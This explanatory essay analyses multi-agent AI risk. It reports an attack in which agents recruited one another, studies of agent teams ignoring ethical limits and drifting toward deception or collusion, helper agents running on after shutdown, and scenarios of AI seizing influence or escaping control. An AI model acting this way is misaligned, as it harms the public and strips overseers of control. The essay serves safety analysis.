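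The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in the summer that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for the "tools" to slow down. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Axios does not say how many employees hold either view.

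OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Its staff have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may itself slow down or hold back. The July attack supports Anthropic's first point, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Outsiders may also know less about models kept internal. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules on reporting incidents may not apply to the model in the July attack.

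## Whether making some of the agents safe is enough

A company that makes its own agents safe still doesn't control the agents that other companies run. Some of those agents may have the same goal, such as keeping the power on, without the same precautions. Estimating how much one company's effort reduces the overall danger starts with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of many agents

Suppose companies run agents 10,000 times in all, each run has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and the runs are independent. On average, these runs would cause ten disasters, and they would almost certainly cause at least one. The table shows what changes if some runs become perfectly safe while the rest keep the 0.1% risk.

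| Runs made perfectly safe | Average number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99.995% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

Making every run ten times safer has the same effect as making nine tenths of them perfectly safe. Either way, the average number of disasters is one, and the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

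If each disaster is limited, like a local blackout, making half of the runs safe prevents half of the harm. But if a single disaster would be irreversible, making half of the runs safe achieves almost nothing, and most of the benefit comes from making the last tenth of runs safe.

These figures also hold only if the number of runs stays the same. If the agents become ten times safer and companies therefore run them ten times as often, there will again be ten disasters on average.

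### Agents that fail together

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose 10,000 runs use the same model, and there is a 0.1% chance that it has a flaw that makes every run fail. The average number of failures is ten, the same as if each run had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, but the chance of any failure is only 0.1%.

Some harms also need many participants, such as an attack that works only if at least 30 agents take part. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case.

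| | No change | Nine tenths made perfectly safe | All made ten times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, one is enough | 99.995% | 63% | 63% |
| Independent failures, 30 needed | 1 in 4 million | practically zero | practically zero |
| All fail together, one or 30 needed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If agents fail independently, making some of them safe helps most against harms that need many participants. If all the unsafe agents fail together, it may not help at all. When 1,000 unsafe agents remain, they can still carry out an attack that needs fewer, though not one that needs 2,000. Agents can also fail together by recruiting one another, as in July 2026, when most of the agents OpenAI launched took no part in the attack but harm still followed.

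Buying agents from several companies makes their failures less alike, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

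Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, and getting a fact wrong is very different from breaking into a server. But the result is a reason for caution when using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

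Agents that make similar choices can also cause harm when none of them has made a mistake. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), four agents decided whether to use a resource that could serve only two of them. If each had tossed a coin, they would have overloaded it 31% of the time. Small language models overloaded it 54% of the time, and large ones 72.5%. The 43 runs differed in several ways at once, so model size may not explain the gap. On a power grid, agents that all chose the cheapest hour to charge their customers' batteries could overload a line in the same way.

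### Safeguards that fail together

Agents from different companies may share weaknesses because their developers use the same safety methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine a system with ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. The risk is one in ten billion if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. A 1% chance of a situation that defeats all ten is enough to raise the total risk to about 1%, even if the safeguards otherwise fail independently.

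Dung and Mai judged seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI has fewer weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than competing systems for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong incentive not to use it.

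They consider it more promising to combine debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which directly changes a network's internal activity. They think the only definite weakness the two methods share is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

These are judgements, not measurements, and some conflict. One conflict concerns *iterated amplification*, a method that trains AI systems by having a person break hard tasks into easier ones. The paper's table marks it as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text, systems trained this way may be prone to both. The analysis is more useful as a list of things to test than as an estimate of risk.

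### Helpers that share the goal but not the limits

Even a safe agent can create unsafe ones when it delegates work. Suppose an agent creates ten helpers, each of which creates ten more, and each of those creates another ten. If every handover has a 1% chance of losing the instruction never to loosen a safety threshold, about 30 of the 1,000 helpers in the last group won't have it.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that instructions do get lost in this way. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents that used the same model. Ten were to write business proposals in situations where US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. The other two were to write software, such as a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

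Teams of agents using Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than single agents but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams 0.38. Single agents refused some tasks, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

Managers in these teams divided the work into narrow tasks, and helpers tended to ignore any limit that the manager hadn't written into their task. For example, an agent preparing financial projections contributed to a proposal without considering whether it was ethical. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored these agents and then stopped emailing them. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program.

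Better training can sometimes prevent this. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the other software task, recommending news articles, the gap stayed at 0.14. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap, although one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. Teams are therefore not always less ethical than their members, but a developer can't assume that a team will behave as well as a single agent.

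Helpers can also be hard to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where somebody shuts down a supervising agent but its helpers keep running unseen. It recommends passing the stop signal on to the helpers, giving each helper only the permissions its task needs, and checking for authorisation before every sensitive action. Permissions are a better safeguard than instructions, because a helper that never received the instruction about thresholds still can't change them without access. Permissions work less well if the helper can find a password or start a copy of itself on somebody else's computer.

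### Competition between agents

Competition could make unsafe agents more common even if most agents start out safe. An agent that will break a rule when nobody is likely to notice has all the options of a law-abiding agent and a few more. If this makes it more profitable, its owner will run more copies and other companies will imitate it, even if nobody wants an agent that breaks rules. AI Impacts similarly points out that different groups can give their systems different goals, and that the safer systems won't necessarily be cheaper or more profitable.

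In several experiments, competition favoured less truthful or less accurate agents. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models became less truthful, even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents received no feedback and didn't know how the market paid for their work. Selection still shifted the population towards agents that wrote less and gave less accurate answers.

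However, dishonesty doesn't always help an agent succeed. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts, and those that could revise their own instructions drifted towards deception. But before they began making revisions, permission to deceive made some of them lie more without helping them win.

Whether unsafe agents spread also depends on what people reward and punish. Suppose the number of rule-breaking agents grows 5% faster than the number of safe ones in each round of competition. If inspectors find and remove one in ten rule-breakers each round, their numbers fall by about 5.5% relative to the safe agents. If inspectors find only one in fifty, their numbers grow by about 3%. People can select for safer agents, just as breeders have selected for tamer animals, but only if they can detect the unsafe behaviour.

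### Acceptable agents in harmful groups

Agents that behave well individually can also influence one another for the worse. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a language model in a group and gave them a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent learned what the others thought and stated its own view. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they studied, the probability that the agent chose the first opinion closely followed

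P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here m is 1 if the whole group holds the first opinion, −1 if it holds the second, and 0 if it is evenly divided. The parameter β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agent's own preference. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the opinion it prefers 69% of the time. If 95% of the group holds the other opinion, the agent chooses its preferred one only 6% of the time, so the group stays where it is. If h is 0.4, the percentages rise to 83% and 12%, and the group gradually returns to the opinion its members prefer. Both kinds of agent look fairly reliable in an evenly divided group, but only the second kind can recover when most of the group starts with the other opinion.

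With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group in this way. On one political topic, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 changed its opinion, and the change lasted after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues refer to "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 out of 85 is a large minority. They also call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of its usual opinion, which needn't involve any harm. By contrast, *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found that groups of agents judging security alerts returned, on average, towards their earlier behaviour after the stubborn agents left.

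A group's safety also depends on how its agents interact. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), changing only the order in which the same agents speak can greatly change the outcome. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites such studies to argue that aligning each agent isn't enough, but concedes that none of them showed the agents were perfectly aligned before interacting. The evidence supports the narrower claim that testing agents one at a time can miss harm that appears when they work together.

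### One rule, different populations

If groups behave differently from their members, a designer could try to choose rules that keep any group safe. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested this with a simple game. Three agents had private resources and had to contribute enough to a common fund. If the fund fell short, a rule determined which agents to eliminate. Chen compared five rules, keeping everything else the same, in 33,924 games across 228 starting positions and seven language models.

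The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

| Who is eliminated if the fund falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

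Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models. A company that chose the safest rule for one model and then switched to another could therefore end up using the least safe rule.

Putting the poorest agent at risk of elimination was dangerous with every model, because the other agents could survive by letting it die. In one starting position, the agents had 1, 5 and 6 units and needed to contribute 10 in total. The two richer agents could have saved everyone, but they could also contribute nothing in the first round and let the rule eliminate the poorest.

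Much of this effect came from naming the victim. When GPT-5.1 agents played a single round under a rule that named the poorest agent as the victim, the group lost a poorest agent in 81% of games. When Chen removed the sentence naming the victim but left the rule unchanged, the figure fell to 22%. Over three rounds, however, it rose to 65% as the agents worked out the rule from who disappeared.

The game is much simpler than real work. It has only three agents, they can't talk to each other, and elimination is the only possible loss. We therefore can't infer much from Chen's percentages about how often real agents would sacrifice one another, but the method could be useful elsewhere. For example, the electricity company could run its agents on the same tasks in a simulation and change only the rule about which agent loses computing time after an outage.

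Rules enforced from outside the agents may be more reliable than instructions given to them. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study in which AI agents colluded in a simulated market. Telling the agents not to collude could fail when collusion was profitable, but outside enforcement during trading could reduce collusion.

### Could safety work make the first failure worse?

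Some philosophers have argued that partial safety can be worse than none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from higher up could kill her. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

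1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures mean that we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument isn't directed against all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments.

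Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three replies. The first is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

The second reply is that the damage from a failure could be limited. They think limiting damage faces the same obstacles, and that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. But they accept that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, as handles on a cliff help a climber avoid falling and give a falling climber something to grab.

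The third reply is that the first failure isn't all that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it is clearly right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree about this case but doubt that AI is similar, because a small AI disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one.

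A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, and that this damage grows by 20% each year. Assume also that only the first failure counts and that the danger ends after ten years.

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of failure within ten years | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.24 |
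| 25% | 94% | 1.63 |
| 10% | 65% | 1.45 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.24 |

Reducing the yearly risk from 50% to 25% makes matters worse, as the argument implies, but reducing it to 5% or less makes them better, because there is then a good chance of ten years passing without a failure. If the danger never ended, failure would be certain at every rate in the table, and a lower rate would only delay it until AI was more powerful. The argument is therefore strongest against modest safety measures if the danger never ends.

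It also assumes that safety measures are what allow AI to become more powerful. In *ai safety a climb to armageddon*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the paper overlooks pausing development, the main measure some safety advocates want. A pause would limit how powerful AI becomes. A reader who thought the argument made an excellent point added that developers are rushing ahead even without promising safety methods. If they would do this anyway, withholding those methods wouldn't stop AI from becoming more powerful.

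### Safe agents as defenders

The calculation so far leaves out anything safe agents might do to prevent disasters. They might repair weaknesses before an unsafe agent finds them, or notice an attack and stop it. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 runs are safe, and the agents in them stop nine in ten of the disasters that the other 1,000 would cause. The chance of a disaster then falls from 63% to 9.5%. If they stop 99 in 100, it falls to 1%.

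In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano discusses a more ambitious argument of this kind, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with goals that conflict with theirs controls 1%. If people split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and as good as the AI at gaining influence, no group has reason to expect a smaller share than the AI's. People would then keep about 99% of the total.

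The argument depends on the assumption that for any strategy the AI can use to gain influence, people have an equally good one available. They don't have to copy the AI's moves, which would always leave them a step behind. The assumption is plausible only if people have safe AI systems of similar ability. AI Impacts also notes that the fair comparison is between advanced AI and people who have the latest technology, including other AI systems.

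Safe agents may not be able to protect people from equally capable unsafe ones if attacking is easier than defending. An AI that doesn't care about people could start a pandemic, and people couldn't respond in kind without harming themselves. It could also prepare before the defenders knew they had an enemy. The defenders also need resources to keep people alive, although this may take only a small share of what they have in a world with very powerful AI.

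Defenders are in a much better position when an attack needs something scarce that they control. If an attacker has to use a large data centre or order DNA from a laboratory, the owners can check each request and refuse suspicious ones. Defenders don't get that chance when an attacker needs only a stolen password and an internet connection.

People who think making only some agents safe could be enough expect attacks to be slow, visible, or dependent on resources that defenders can withhold. They also expect safe agents to be about as capable as unsafe ones. People who think this approach will fail expect that one hidden attacker could do irreversible damage before anyone responded. Which side is right could depend on the kind of harm. A fraud that takes months and thousands of bank transfers gives defenders many chances to stop it, whereas an engineered virus may give them very few after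 its release.

The safe agents can also fail together. Suppose they normally stop 99 in 100 disasters, but there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them miss every one. The chance that a disaster gets through then rises from 1% to about 6%, mostly because of the shared flaw. Adding more copies of the same agent wouldn't reduce that part of the risk, because the copies would have the same flaw. The electricity company would do better to add a different kind of protection, such as a mechanical breaker that no software can override.
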